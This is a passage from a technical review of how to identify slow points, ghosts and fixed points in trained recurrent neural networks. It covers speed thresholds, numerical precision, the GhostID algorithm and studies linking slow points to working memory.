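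*Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* selects points by rank instead of by a speed threshold. It takes about 1,000 slow points from each memory period of the task and keeps the slowest 100 for its stability analysis. This rule yields 100 points for every network, even one with no slow points. A comparison between networks may therefore mix slow points from one with fairly fast points from another, so the results need to include the values of q.

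### Converting q into delay or drift

At a ghost, the full passage time is T = π/(β^(1/2) (2q)^(1/4)), as derived in the previous section. Solving for q gives the value at which a ghost causes a delay of T:

q = π⁴/(2β²T⁴)

On a slow manifold, a state that moves at a steady speed drifts over a trial of length T by about

D ≈ T√(2q)

To keep the drift below ε, the analyst therefore needs q ≤ ½(ε/T)². The two conversions differ greatly, as the next table shows for β = 1.

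| q | Speed | Time to pass a ghost | Drift on a slow manifold in 100 time units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.014 | 26 | 1.4 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.00045 | 150 | 0.045 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000014 | 840 | 0.0014 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.0000014 | 2,600 | 0.00014 |

Cutting q by a factor of 10,000 reduces a memory's drift a hundredfold but lengthens a ghost's delay only tenfold, so a threshold that is extremely strict for a memory can be quite ordinary for a ghost.

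The system x′ = r + x² is again a useful example. When the state starts at x = 0, q is r²/2 and the delay is π/(2√r). For a delay of 100, r is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ and q is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. For a delay of 1,000, r is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ and q is about 3 × 10⁻¹². An analyst with a cut-off of 10⁻¹⁰ would call the second point a fixed point and reject the first. Both are slow points, and the cut-off only separates delays longer than about 420 from shorter ones.

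The state stays near either ghost throughout a trial of 50 time units, so rejecting the first ghost would omit the mechanism that keeps it there. In a trial of 5,000 time units the state leaves either ghost, so calling the second a fixed point would wrongly predict that it stays.

This suggests using two thresholds. A loose threshold, based on the trial length, selects the points slow enough to affect the task. For a trial of 100 time units, it would be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ for a memory that is allowed to drift by 0.05. To include every ghost that could delay the state by 100 units, it would be about 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ with β = 1, and higher if shorter delays matter too. A trial ten times longer lowers the memory value by a factor of 100 and the ghost value by a factor of 10,000. A much stricter threshold, close to the limit of numerical precision, then helps to decide which of the selected points are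 fixed.

For a memory, measuring drift in the output is better still. If the output is wᵀx, this drift is T|wᵀF(x*)|. Two points with the same q can have very different output drifts, because movement at right angles to w does not change the output for as long as it stays in that direction. In the averaging network, the analyst should check the drift of each stored value, because the older of the two stored pulses will also affect later outputs.

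### Why the same number means different things in different networks

If a simulation updates a continuous network in steps of Δt and the units have a time constant of τ, each step moves the state by Δt/τ times its speed per time constant, so q per step is (Δt/τ)² times q per time constant. Yamaguti and Nakamura's networks have steps of 1 millisecond and an initial time constant of 50 milliseconds, so (Δt/τ)² is 0.0004. Their acceptance threshold of 5 × 10⁻¹¹ per step therefore corresponds to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ in units of that time constant, which is about 2,500 times larger. The conversion is approximate because training gives each unit its own time constant. Halving the step in any such simulation would divide every q per step by four without changing the network's behaviour.

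The value of q depends on the number of units because it is a sum over them. If N units each change at a rate s, q is ½Ns², so the same movement per unit gives a q ten times larger in a network of 1,000 units than in one of 100. The passage time at a ghost stays the same, since β falls as γ rises. Averaging the squares over units removes this dependence but makes q smaller by a factor of N, so a threshold meant for the sum no longer applies.

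Distances also depend on N. A merging or filtering distance of 1 allows each unit to differ by 0.1 in a network of 100 units, but by 0.41 in a network of six. *Trainability, Expressivity and Interpretability in Gated Neural ODEs* analyses networks of both sizes.

Rescaling the activity by a factor c multiplies q by c². Dividing q by the variance of the states during the task, summed over units, removes its dependence on c and N, leaving only its dependence on time units. Few thresholds stated this way would need adjusting between networks.

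The choice of state variable has a similar effect. A unit with an activation of 3 is on the flat part of the hyperbolic tangent, where the slope is about 0.01. If most of the movement is in such units, q calculated from firing rates is about 10,000 times smaller than q calculated from activations, although the trajectories take the same time.

### Where numerical precision sets the limit

Single precision, the default in rnntoolkit and canns, represents numbers near 1 with an error of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If each of N units contributes an error of this size to F(h) − h, the smallest q that can be reliably distinguished from zero is about ½N(6 × 10⁻⁸)², or roughly 2 × 10⁻¹³ for 100 units and 2 × 10⁻¹² for 1,000. The default tolerance of 10⁻¹² is therefore close to this limit, and q may reach it only by chance in a large network.

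Double precision has a rounding error of about 10⁻¹⁶, which limits how low q can go to near 10⁻³⁰ for networks of this size. Sussillo and Barak's tolerance of 10⁻³⁰ in effect means continuing until rounding prevents further progress. The stricter tolerance of Jamkhandi and colleagues also requires double precision in a network with about a hundred active units, whether it applies to q or to speed.

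The precision limit matters most for long-lasting ghosts. The ghost with a delay of 1,000 has a q of 3 × 10⁻¹². In a 100-unit network, this is only about fifteen times the single-precision limit, so an analyst could easily mistake the ghost for a fixed point whose q is nonzero only because of rounding error. In double precision, this q is 18 orders of magnitude above the limit, so if the optimizer has converged and q is still 3 × 10⁻¹², the point is not fixed.

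Rounding can even keep the state at a ghost permanently. Suppose the slow unit has an activity of 1 + x, with x′ = r + x² and r = 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, and the simulation takes steps of 0.02 time units. At x = 0 the activity should increase by 5 × 10⁻⁸ per step. In single precision, the next number above 1 is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ away, so each sum rounds back to 1 and the state never moves. The simulation therefore shows a stable memory, although under the exact equations the state would leave after 1,000 time units.

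### Checking that the threshold does not decide the result

The easiest check is to plot the logarithm of q for every point before applying any threshold. If the values form two groups with a wide gap, any threshold in the gap classifies the points the same way. Yamaguti and Nakamura had a similar margin for the two fixed points they analysed in detail, where the search reached values below 10⁻¹⁸ and the threshold was 10⁻¹⁰. A continuous spread of values suggests a slow manifold, several ghosts of different strength or an optimizer that has not converged. In the last case, running the optimizer for longer lowers q.

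The plot is informative only if the optimizer ran to convergence. If it stopped at the first value below a tolerance, the values will pile up just under that tolerance, creating a peak that reflects the software setting.

Varying the threshold shows whether the interpretation depends on it. In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) trained a gated network to store three bits while also training a set of linear systems to approximate it. The slowest points formed eight clusters, one for each possible memory. When they raised the threshold, more points appeared between the clusters, all marginally stable (a small displacement neither grows nor shrinks much). A network trained in the ordinary way on the same task had saddles there instead.

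An analyst using a strict threshold would describe eight separate memories, while a looser threshold would also include the slow regions that join them. Both descriptions are accurate on their own timescales, and the length of the trial determines which one is relevant. Trials in this task lasted 25 steps, so even a point with q = 10⁻⁶ would drift only about 0.035 per trial.

It also helps to run the network from each accepted point for much longer than a trial, with no noise and constant input, as Sussillo and Barak did on their memory sheet. The run should use double precision, because of the rounding problem described above. It should also last several times the delay predicted from the point's q, because a state that has not moved after 1,000 time units may still be near a ghost with a delay of 5,000.

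A state can also leave a real fixed point if that point is unstable, so leaving does not prove that the point was a ghost. Yamaguti and Nakamura found an unstable fixed point in one network around which displacements grow by 0.8% per millisecond step. A displacement of 10⁻⁸ would reach order one after about 2,300 steps, well within the 4,500 steps of a rhythm interval. The analyst has to look at the eigenvalues and at how the state leaves before deciding why it left.

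The analyst can calculate all the fixed points exactly when the network's activation function consists of straight pieces, such as one that stays at zero below a threshold and rises linearly above it. The thresholds divide the state space into regions, and the network is linear within each region. Solving one set of linear equations per region gives a candidate, which is a fixed point if it lies inside that region. The number of regions makes this difficult, since 100 units with this activation function have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, about 10³⁰.

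Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, showed that low-rank networks avoid this explosion. If the recurrent weight matrix has rank R, the dynamics take place in R dimensions, and N thresholds can cut an R-dimensional space into at most

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, R)

regions, where C(N, r) is the number of ways to choose r units from N. For 100 units and rank two this is 5,051, and each region requires solving only two equations. On a network with 17 fixed points, an approximate search method that Pals and colleagues used for comparison generally missed some of them.

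The exact method does not locate slow points, but it can distinguish them from fixed points without a threshold. If a numerical search finds a point with a tiny q and the exact list has no fixed point there, the point is a slow point. For a rank-one network with smooth units, one can make a similar check by plotting the rate of change of the single latent variable and finding where it crosses zero.

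Piecewise-linear units do need a different conversion from q to delay. Two fixed points in such a network typically meet at a corner between two linear regions, where the flow looks like x′ = r + c|x| instead of r + x². Integrating from −L to L gives

T = (2/c) ln(1 + cL/r)

With c = L = 1, reducing r from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ lengthens the delay from 9 to 28, whereas the smooth formula π/√r gives an increase from 31 to about 3,100. A network with many units has many corners, which can approximate a smooth curve, so the square-root law may hold until the bottleneck becomes narrower than the distance between corners. In narrower bottlenecks, long delays require a much smaller r than the smooth formula implies.

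### What to report

A threshold written as a bare number tells the reader little. To let someone else judge or repeat the analysis, a paper should state:

- how it defines q, including whether there is a factor of ½, whether it sums or averages over units, and whether the state consists of activations or firing rates;
- the time step, the time constant and the constant input during the search;
- how many starting states it used and where they came from;
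- the optimizer, its stopping tolerance and iteration limit, the numerical precision, and how many searches ended at the limit;
- the acceptance threshold, together with the drift or delay it allows over one trial;
- the rules for merging duplicates and discarding outliers, and how many points each rule removed;
- the distribution of q before filtering, and whether the conclusions survive a threshold 100 times higher or lower;
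- how long the test runs from the accepted points lasted, and how far the state and the output moved.

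## Telling a ghost from other causes of slow movement

The Jacobian has a zero eigenvalue at every minimum of speed where the state is still moving, as the earlier discussion of linearization showed. More precisely,

F(x*)ᵀ J(x*) = 0

In words, the flow vector F(x*) is a left eigenvector of the Jacobian J with eigenvalue zero. (A left eigenvector multiplies the matrix from the left, and in a network with non-symmetric weights it usually points in a different direction from the ordinary, right eigenvector.) Dinc and colleagues base their definition of a ghost on this condition. But the condition holds whatever causes the slowness, and it also holds at non-zero maxima of speed, so a zero eigenvalue at such a point is not evidence of a ghost.

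Zheng, Beck and colleagues (2024), in *Ghost states underlying spatial and temporal patterns*, give a discrete-time example with one variable. For an update rule f, the gradient of q is (f(x) − x)(f′(x) − 1). It vanishes at fixed points and also wherever f′(x) = 1, the discrete-time form of the zero eigenvalue. In their cubic map, f′(x) = 1 at x ≈ 0.136 and x ≈ 0.614. The second point is a maximum of q at every parameter value they considered. The first is a maximum while there are fixed points on both sides of it, and becomes a minimum only when a saddle-node bifurcation removes both fixed points.

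An eigenvalue that is merely close to zero is ambiguous too. The equation x′ = r + x² has a stable fixed point with eigenvalue −0.002 when r = −10⁻⁶, and a ghost with eigenvalue 0 when r = +10⁻⁶. These are hard to tell apart in a list of eigenvalues from a trained network, but the state stays at the fixed point forever and passes the ghost in about 3,100 time units.

### Three definitions of a ghost

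Dinc and colleagues define a ghost as a slow point (a strict, non-zero local minimum of speed) that is stable in every direction transverse to the flow. They describe ghosts as remnants of saddle-node bifurcations, but their formal definition includes neither a parameter nor a bifurcation.

As written, their stability condition covers only left eigenvectors perpendicular to the flow, and a network with non-symmetric weights may have none. Suppose the flow is along the first axis and the Jacobian has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). Its eigenvalues are 0 and 1, so the point is unstable. It still meets the condition because the other left eigenvector, (1, 1), is not perpendicular to the flow. A safer condition, which they apply to their own full-rank networks, is that all the other eigenvalues have negative real parts.

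Zheng and colleagues define a ghost as a cost-function minimum whose value rises from zero when a parameter passes a saddle-node bifurcation. For fixed points, their cost function is q. They warn that a non-zero minimum may have no connection to any fixed point, so they follow it as the parameter changes and call it a ghost if its value reaches zero. The minimum's location depends on the cost function. In a recurrent network, calculating q from activations or from firing rates gives slightly different locations, which coincide only at the bifurcation.

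Koch and Nandan set three conditions:

- The point is the non-zero minimum of q within some bounded region.
- Every trajectory eventually leaves that region.
- Somewhere in parameter space there is a parent saddle-node, which the point approaches as the parameters approach the bifurcation, and which is nearer than any other.

They expect most long delays to meet the first two conditions, so the third is what makes a ghost special.

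| | Dinc and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Koch and Nandan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow point with an unstable direction | A slow point but not a ghost | Can be a ghost | Can be a ghost, called "non-attracting" |
| Parent saddle-node | Not in the formal definition | Required | Required, and must be the nearest |
| Test used in practice | Eigenvalues at the minimum | Following the minimum until q reaches zero | Eigenvalues along a trajectory |

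The disagreement about unstable directions is mostly about vocabulary. When two fixed points merge, both may already be unstable in some other direction, and the slow region they leave is then unstable in that direction too. Dinc and colleagues exclude such points because they are interested in ghosts that funnel activity. Their search found a slow point of this kind in one full-rank network partway through training, but not later. Koch and Nandan call both kinds ghosts and state whether each one attracts, which keeps the link to the bifurcation and loses no information.

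### Whether the bifurcation has to have happened

Dinc and colleagues trained a rank-one network to wait 100 milliseconds before responding, and checked its fixed points after every round of training. They always found exactly one between −15 and 15, so the network had formed a ghost without going through a bifurcation. With a higher learning rate, the same kind of network crossed a saddle-node bifurcation. The ghost's parent bifurcation therefore existed at nearby weights, although the successful run never reached it. This satisfies Koch and Nandan's third condition, which concerns the parameter space and not the history of training.

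There is almost always a parent if the analyst may give each unit its own constant input. Suppose x* is a strict minimum of q with speed γ, and the analyst adds the input −sF(x*) and raises s from 0.

1. The Jacobian does not change, so x* still meets the left-eigenvector condition, and its speed falls to (1 − s)γ.
2. For s below 1, x* also remains a minimum. The matrix of second derivatives of q is now a weighted average of the original one, which curves upwards in every direction, and JᵀJ, which never curves downwards.
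3. At s = 1, x* becomes a fixed point with a zero eigenvalue.
4. Just above s = 1 it splits into two fixed points, at ±√((s − 1)γ/β) along the slow direction, where β is the curvature coefficient from the passage-time formula.

The argument requires only that J has a single zero eigenvalue and no purely imaginary ones. In the two-variable example with a = 0.3, setting s = 1.1 gives two fixed points 0.49 apart.

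Since a parent is so easy to find, it is more useful to measure how far away it is. In the rate network, changing the weights by −F(x*)φ(x*)ᵀ/|φ(x*)|² also stops the state at x*. The size of this change, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is γ/|φ(x*)|. With 100 units firing at about 0.5 and a speed γ of 0.001, the size is 0.0002. The size is a first-order estimate of the distance to the bifurcation, and rescaling some parameters relative to others can change which saddle-node is nearest.

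A bifurcation may explain very little about slow movement when the network's parameters are far from it. In the cubic map that Zheng and colleagues studied, the bifurcation occurs at a parameter value of about 0.1116. At 0.1117, the state spends nearly every step close to the ghost. At 0.15, the minimum still exists but has no discernible effect on where the state goes.

### How GhostID works

Koch and Nandan could not search the whole parameter space for parent saddle-nodes, so they replaced their third condition with one that a program can check along a trajectory. Their algorithm, GhostID, has three steps:

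1. Find the local minima of q along a simulated trajectory.
2. Take the stretch of trajectory within a small radius of each minimum, and check that the state leaves this neighbourhood.
3. Calculate the eigenvalues of the Jacobian along the stretch. If at least one changes from negative to positive, record a ghost. The number that change sign is the ghost's dimension, meaning its number of slow directions.

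The third step separates a ghost from a saddle. As a state passes a saddle, the eigenvalues keep their signs while the motion turns from an attracting direction to a repelling one. At a ghost, the state keeps moving in roughly the same direction, and the eigenvalue for that direction changes sign. Koch and colleagues had already mapped this difference in a two-variable system, where the larger eigenvalue was positive throughout the slow region around the saddle but changed from negative to positive across the ghost.

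GhostID rests on a conjecture that Koch and Nandan have not proved: that near a ghost one eigenvalue per slow direction changes from negative to positive, roughly in proportion to distance. For a single slow direction, a short calculation supports it. In the notation of the passage-time derivation, the eigenvalue changes at the rate vᵀh[ṽ, ṽ] = 2β per unit of distance along ṽ. The state moves at speed γ along v, so at the slowest point

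dλ/dt = 2γβ = 2r

The slope of the eigenvalue against time also allows a check that GhostID does not include. It predicts a full passage time of π√(2/(dλ/dt)), which the analyst can compare with the delay in the simulation. A large mismatch suggests that something other than the ghost is slowing the state.

The calculation does not cover ghosts with several slow directions. It also does not show that only ghosts produce a sign change, and Koch and Nandan accept that other mechanisms might.

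### How GhostID performed in tests

One of the test systems was a model of corals and macroalgae (seaweeds) competing for space on a reef. The trajectory slowed down twice before settling at a stable fixed point. The first time, it was passing a saddle, and no eigenvalue changed sign. The second time, one eigenvalue went from negative to positive, and GhostID reported a ghost, which earlier work on the model had also proposed. Numerical error created spurious minima of q once the state had settled. Koch and Nandan removed them by requiring each minimum to be at least 50 time steps wide.

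GhostID correctly reported no ghosts in a predator–prey model whose cycle passes close to two saddles, or in a model of three competing species whose trajectory spends longer near its saddles on every round. Koch and Nandan also prove that if all the eigenvalues at a fixed point have non-zero real parts, none can change sign within a small enough neighbourhood of that point, whose size depends on the system. For x′ = r + x² with r below 0, the sign changes at a distance of √|r| from the saddle, so this neighbourhood shrinks to zero as r approaches the bifurcation at 0.

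The FitzHugh–Nagumo model, a simplified neuron, tests a different cause of slowness. Its voltage u changes quickly and its recovery variable v slowly:

u′ = u − u³ − v
v′ = 0.01(u − v/2)

GhostID again reported no ghost, and a hand calculation confirms this. The determinant of the Jacobian, 0.01(½ + 3u²/2), is never zero, so the Jacobian has no zero eigenvalue anywhere and q cannot have a non-zero minimum.

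The same model shows how GhostID could report a false ghost. The state creeps along a slow branch until the branch ends at u ≈ 0.58, where the real part of an eigenvalue does change from negative to positive. The slowest point on the branch is at u ≈ 0.83, roughly 0.3 away from the end. The default radius of 0.05 leaves the end out, but a radius of 0.4 would include it and probably cause this error. Koch and Nandan advise starting with a small radius and increasing it until the plotted eigenvalues look reasonably smooth. The radius should not be much larger than that.

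The algorithm also found known ghosts in models of cell signalling, gene regulation and charge-density waves. An optional mode accepts eigenvalues that stay near zero and follow a straight line. This mode is more sensitive, but it falsely detected a ghost in a toy model with one slow variable. It is off by default and should stay off when testing whether a ghost exists.

The dimension GhostID reports for a ghost is less reliable than the detection itself. In a model of two interacting climate systems, the reported dimension of one ghost rose from 1 to 2 when Koch and Nandan slowed one system relative to the other. The slowing changed both the eigenvalues around the ghost and the paths trajectories took through that region.

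### A decision procedure

For a trained network, the following order puts the cheap tests first:

1. Fix the input at its value during the slow period, remove any noise and use double precision. Find the slowest state on a trajectory from the task.
2. Minimize q from that state, and record both q and the ratio |JᵀF|/|F|, which is a rate. At a ghost, the ratio falls far below 1/T, where T is the delay, while q levels off above zero. Near an ordinary fixed point, q keeps falling and the ratio settles at about the size of the slowest eigenvalue.
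3. Try Newton's method, which repeatedly replaces x with x − J⁻¹F. It converges rapidly on a nearby fixed point but jumps about at a ghost. For x′ = −0.01 + x², starting at 0.05, it gives 0.125, 0.1025 and 0.10003, closing in on the fixed point at 0.1. For x′ = 0.01 + x² it gives −0.075, 0.029 and −0.157, and never settles.
4. Calculate the eigenvalues along the slow part of the trajectory, and note whether the direction of motion changes there.
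5. Vary a constant input or a weight slightly, and look for a pair of fixed points.

| Cause of slowness | Minimizing q further | Eigenvalues while the state is slow | Changing the input or a weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost | q levels off above zero at an isolated point | One changes from negative to positive | Two fixed points appear together |
| Passage near a saddle | q falls to the rounding limit at a point beside the trajectory | Some positive and some negative throughout | The saddle already exists and shifts gradually |
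| Slow manifold | The search ends at different slow points, depending on where it starts | One or more stay near zero over a wide region | Fixed points appear, vanish or move far along the manifold |
| Explicitly slow variables | The search drifts far away, mainly along those variables | Some stay small without changing sign | No pair appears at the slow place |
| Stable fixed point found imprecisely | q falls to the rounding limit close by | All negative, and the state never leaves | The fixed point shifts gradually |

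In the last step, one new fixed point is not enough to identify a ghost, because an input that exactly cancels the movement at any state will turn that state into a fixed point. Near a ghost, there are no fixed points until the input reaches a critical strength. Above that strength there are two, and the distance between them grows as the square root of the amount by which the input exceeds it.

The input −sF(x*) is the easiest one to try, since x* stays where it is all the way to the bifurcation. But it drives every unit separately, which no input in the task may do. The analyst should then repeat the test with a task input or a weight. If p is the parameter, the lowest speed changes at the rate

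dγ/dp = vᵀ ∂F/∂p

where v is the direction of flow. For the weight from unit j to unit i in the rate network, this is vᵢφ(xⱼ). Dividing γ by the size of this rate estimates how far p has to move, and the sign of the rate gives the direction. The analyst moves p in small steps and restarts each search from the previous minimum. If the point is a ghost of a bifurcation in p, its speed should fall to zero almost in a straight line.

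Zheng and colleagues used this kind of continuation on an equation that describes flame fronts, among other things. One of their searches for repeating patterns stalled at a small non-zero cost, which earlier work would have treated as a failure. When they reduced the length of the system from 39 to about 38.889, the cost fell to zero and a pair of true repeating patterns appeared. A failed search for a fixed point in a trained network should be followed up in the same way. Continuation can also be inconclusive. Some of their minima turned into maxima as the parameter moved away from the bifurcation, so if a minimum vanishes before q reaches zero, a different parameter should be varied.

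Explicitly slow variables can be harder to recognise in a network than in the neuron model, because training may give some units long time constants. Changing those time constants can reveal whether they cause the delay. If unit i follows τᵢxᵢ′ = Gᵢ(x), then τᵢ affects how fast the unit moves but not where the fixed points are or where the Jacobian has a zero eigenvalue. Halving the time constants of the slow units alone should roughly halve a delay that those units cause, but should hardly change one caused by a ghost that mainly involves other units. Both causes can be present, in which case the delay changes but the minimum of q remains.

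On a slow manifold, a small push along the manifold leaves a lasting displacement, whereas at a ghost it mainly changes when the state leaves. Eigenvalues also help, but their interpretation depends on whether the network runs in continuous time or discrete steps. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) reports many eigenvalues near 0 in networks that update in discrete steps. In such networks, slow directions have eigenvalues near 1, while eigenvalues near 0 indicate strong attraction to the manifold.

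Summary statistics can hide the differences between a ghost and other causes of slow movement. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* takes the largest eigenvalue magnitude at each of the 100 slowest points and averages it across tasks and training runs. An average near 1 could come from a ghost, a slow manifold or a stable point close to a bifurcation. To distinguish them, the analyst needs the eigenvalues at successive points along a trajectory.

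### Applying the tests to large trained networks

Koch and Nandan looked for ghosts in systems of up to 12 variables, none of which was a trained network. Dinc and colleagues identified ghosts in two trained full-rank networks of 100 units. They relied on the Jacobian, which had one eigenvalue close to zero and the rest negative, and they report no continuation to a saddle-node. Any minimum of speed where the speed is not zero has a zero eigenvalue, so the informative findings are the non-zero speed and the negative sign of the other eigenvalues. The slow points in these two networks are probably ghosts, because a constant input easily produces a parent bifurcation, but nobody has measured how far they are from their bifurcations.

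A network's size alone should not prevent such a measurement. Zheng and colleagues followed ghosts in a three-dimensional simulation of fluid convection, using a method whose memory use and computing time grow only in proportion to the number of variables. Their simulation also shows why continuation is useful. At a heating parameter of 3,326, just past the bifurcation at 3,325.7, the flow nearly stopped at the ghost. At 3,500, its lowest speed was more than a hundred times higher and the slowdown was slight, but the flow still took on the ghost's spatial pattern. A trained network could likewise follow a path shaped by a ghost without depending on the ghost for a delay.

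The eigenvalue test is likely to be harder to scale to large networks. A network of 100 units has 100 eigenvalues at every time step, and software may list them in a different order from one step to the next. GhostID can sort them, but this option is off by default. Pairs of real eigenvalues can also merge into complex ones, and an eigenvalue unrelated to the slow direction may happen to cross zero. One workaround is to follow only the eigenvalue whose left eigenvector lines up with the flow at the slowest point.

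The radius, like a merging distance, also has to suit the number of units. The bottleneck's half-width, √(γ/β), is a more natural choice than a fixed 0.05 because it adapts to both the network and the ghost.

Noise and changing inputs also complicate the analysis, because Koch and Nandan designed the method for deterministic systems with fixed parameters. Noise can push the state back and forth across the ghost, making the eigenvalue change sign repeatedly. In an artificial network, the analyst can switch off the noise and freeze the input. If the input changes during the delay, the analyst has to repeat the tests at several frozen values, and a ghost present at one value may be gone at the next.

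*Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026) shows that one can track eigenvalues across a bifurcation in a network of 300 variables. The network, a reservoir in which training adjusts only the output weights, predicted a bifurcation at a parameter value of about 3.62, close to the true value of 3.6. This was a Hopf bifurcation, which leaves no ghost because the fixed point gives way to an oscillation but does not disappear. A network near a Hopf bifurcation can also settle slowly, but it spirals around an actual fixed point, and a complex pair of eigenvalues causes the slowness.

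## Reading memory from slow points and slow manifolds

Memory is the easiest function to connect with slow movement because the task determines how slowly the state must move for a stored value to stay recognisable until the network uses it. To show that a slow region holds a memory, the analyst needs evidence that the state's position in the region encodes the stored value, and that the memory fades sooner when the state moves faster there.

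### A sheet that stores two numbers

The standard example is the network that Sussillo and Barak trained to average the last two input pulses. Each pulse lasts one second and has a random height between −1 and 1, and a second input marks when a pulse is present. The next pulse arrives 5 to 30 seconds later, and the network's output has to be correct only in the moment before it arrives. The network must store more than the current average, because the next average includes the newer pulse but not the older one. After training, the network's mean squared error was about 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.0003.

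At every slow point on the network's two-dimensional sheet, two eigenvalues are close to zero, and activity decays quickly along the other 98 directions. The number of slow directions matches the number of stored values, and a linear readout of the state recovers both values.

The sheet contains two fixed points. One attracts along both directions of the sheet, and the other is a saddle within it. In the 1,000-second runs, the state drifted along paths shaped by these two points. In a normal trial of about 30 seconds, a pulse throws the state off the sheet. The state then returns to a new place and hardly moves. The long runs show where a memory would eventually end up, but they are a poor guide to what the network remembers during the task, because a trial is too short for the stable point to pull different memories together.

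In the test with local linear systems, Sussillo and Barak simulated the one-second pulse with the full network and used the linear systems only for the next 20 seconds. Pulses spread evenly between −1 and 1 have a variance of 1/3, so the errors of 0.0067 for the new pulse and 0.074 for the previous one are about 2% and 22% of it. Linear flow near the sheet therefore accounts for most of what happens after a pulse, but the test does not cover the effect of the pulse itself.

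The sheet also survived weight noise of 0.006, with a mean squared error below 0.01 averaged over 50 altered copies of the network and 1,000 examples on each. This is up to 100,000 times the original mean squared error, so the typical error grew by a factor of up to about 300. Finely tuned weights are therefore needed for the memory to be precise, but not for it to exist. Because the noise changed everything about the network at once, this test cannot isolate the effect of speed.

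### Slower points and longer memories

Haviv, Rivkind and Barak (2019), in *Understanding and Controlling Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied speed more directly, in networks that store one of ten categories. Each trial lasts 20 steps. The network receives an image of random noise at every step except one, when it receives a real picture, either a handwritten digit from MNIST or a small photograph from CIFAR-10. At least five steps later, a trigger signals that it must output the picture's class. At every other step it must output "null".

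The networks used gated recurrent units (GRUs) or long short-term memory units (LSTMs), two standard designs in which gates control how much of the old state to keep. They had 200 units for the digits and 400 for the photographs, which a convolutional network processed first.

Training on the full task failed because the networks learned to output "null" all the time. Haviv and colleagues avoided this with two curricula. The vocabulary curriculum began with two classes and gradually added the rest. The delay curriculum began with trials of up to 6 steps and lengthened them to 20.

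Both curricula gave similar accuracy on ordinary trials. LSTMs reached 97.3% on test digits with the delay curriculum and 95.2% with the vocabulary curriculum, and GRUs reached 72.0% and 69.8% on photographs. When Haviv and colleagues extended the delay far beyond 20 steps, the difference grew, and the delay curriculum gave better accuracy for both datasets and both kinds of unit.

Accuracy fell at long delays but did not drop to chance, as it would have if the memory were purely transient. Plots of the network's state suggest that only some classes had stable fixed points, which preserve a class indefinitely. After 20 steps the states formed ten separate clouds, one per class. After 1,000 steps some clouds had shrunk to a point and others had disappeared. If only six of the ten classes have stable points, for example, accuracy should level off at around 60%.

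Haviv and colleagues found the slow points by averaging the states of each class after a 15-step delay and minimizing the speed from there, with the input fixed at the average noise image. Every search ended at a local minimum of speed where the network's output was the correct class. Slower points were associated with higher accuracy for their class after 1,000 steps, or 500 for photographs, in every combination of dataset, unit type and curriculum. The delay curriculum produced slower points on average, which fits its advantage at long delays.

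The same relation appeared in a matching task, where the network judges whether a second digit belongs to the same class as the first. Networks learned this task without a curriculum, so the relation does not depend on training in stages.

The passage-time formula suggests why the speeds varied so much. If a slow point is a ghost, a full passage of 20 steps requires γβ to be about 0.025, while one of 1,000 steps requires about 0.00001. Training on 20-step trials does little to push γβ below 0.025, so which classes end up with smaller values may depend on chance during training. This is only a plausible reading, because Haviv and colleagues did not test whether the points were ghosts, and the clouds that shrank to a point suggest that some were stable fixed points. The noise images also continued throughout the delay, so the network could lose a class because noise pushed the state away before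 drift did.

### How new memories disturb old ones

Haviv and colleagues also traced the slow points backwards through training. They used a slow point from the trained network as the starting state for a search in the network one training step earlier, and repeated this back to the start of training. Under the delay curriculum, the points slowed down gradually. Under the vocabulary curriculum, the speeds of all the points jumped whenever a new class was added.

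One might expect the earliest classes to end up with the slowest points, since they had the most training, but they did not. Each new class took over a slow point that had previously belonged to an older class. In one network, for instance, the point for class 8 came from class 5. When class 8 arrived, accuracy fell for all the existing classes, and it fell most for class 5. (Haviv and colleagues used noisier images here to make the losses easier to see.)

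Across all class introductions in three GRU networks, accuracy fell more for the class that lost a point than for the other existing classes on average. LSTMs showed the same pattern. The search could in principle have jumped from one slow point to another during the sudden changes, so Haviv and colleagues checked how far each point moved when a new class was introduced. The movements were smaller than the distances to the other points.

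One reason the vocabulary curriculum produces weaker memories is that adding a class damages an existing one. This also means that two networks can pass the same test at 20 steps even though their slow points have very different histories.

### What the speed penalty shows

A correlation between speed and memory leaves open whether slowing the points would help. Haviv and colleagues tried it by adding a penalty to the training loss:

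L′ = L + λ Σᵢ S(ξᵢ)

Here L is the ordinary loss, S is the speed, ξᵢ is a representative state for class i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. After the original 140,000 training steps, training continued with the penalty for another 5,000. A control network had the same extra training without the penalty.

The penalty greatly improved accuracy at long delays and made the slow points slower, while accuracy at ordinary delays stayed almost unchanged. It worked about equally well whether ξᵢ was the slow point or the average state of the class. The average is more convenient because it needs no search and slow points move as training continues. The method avoids training on very long trials, which would take far more computation.

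This is the closest thing to a causal test of slow points in memory. The control rules out extra training time as the explanation. But the penalty changes the weights, so besides reducing speed it may strengthen the attraction towards the representative states or widen the region from which the state returns to them. Either effect would protect a memory from the noise images even if the drift stayed the same. A useful further control would penalize speed by a similar amount at states unrelated to the stored classes.

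The penalty may also have turned some slow points into stable fixed points. Because it uses the speed and not its square, its gradient with respect to speed does not shrink as the speed approaches zero. Speed alone cannot show whether a memory lasts because a stable point has appeared or because a ghost has become slower, but the eigenvalues and a longer run without noise could.

The experiment also slowed the points for all ten classes together. A sharper test would speed up the point for one class and leave the other nine unchanged. If speed causes forgetting, the network should forget that class sooner and remember the others for as long as before.

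### Why a broken continuous attractor still remembers

A network needs only ten separate places in state space to remember one of ten classes, but an angle or a brightness can take any value in a range. The ideal memory for such a value is a continuous attractor, which is an attracting line, ring or surface made entirely of fixed points. Small weight changes can destroy this continuum, but Ságodi and colleagues explain why the memory can survive them.

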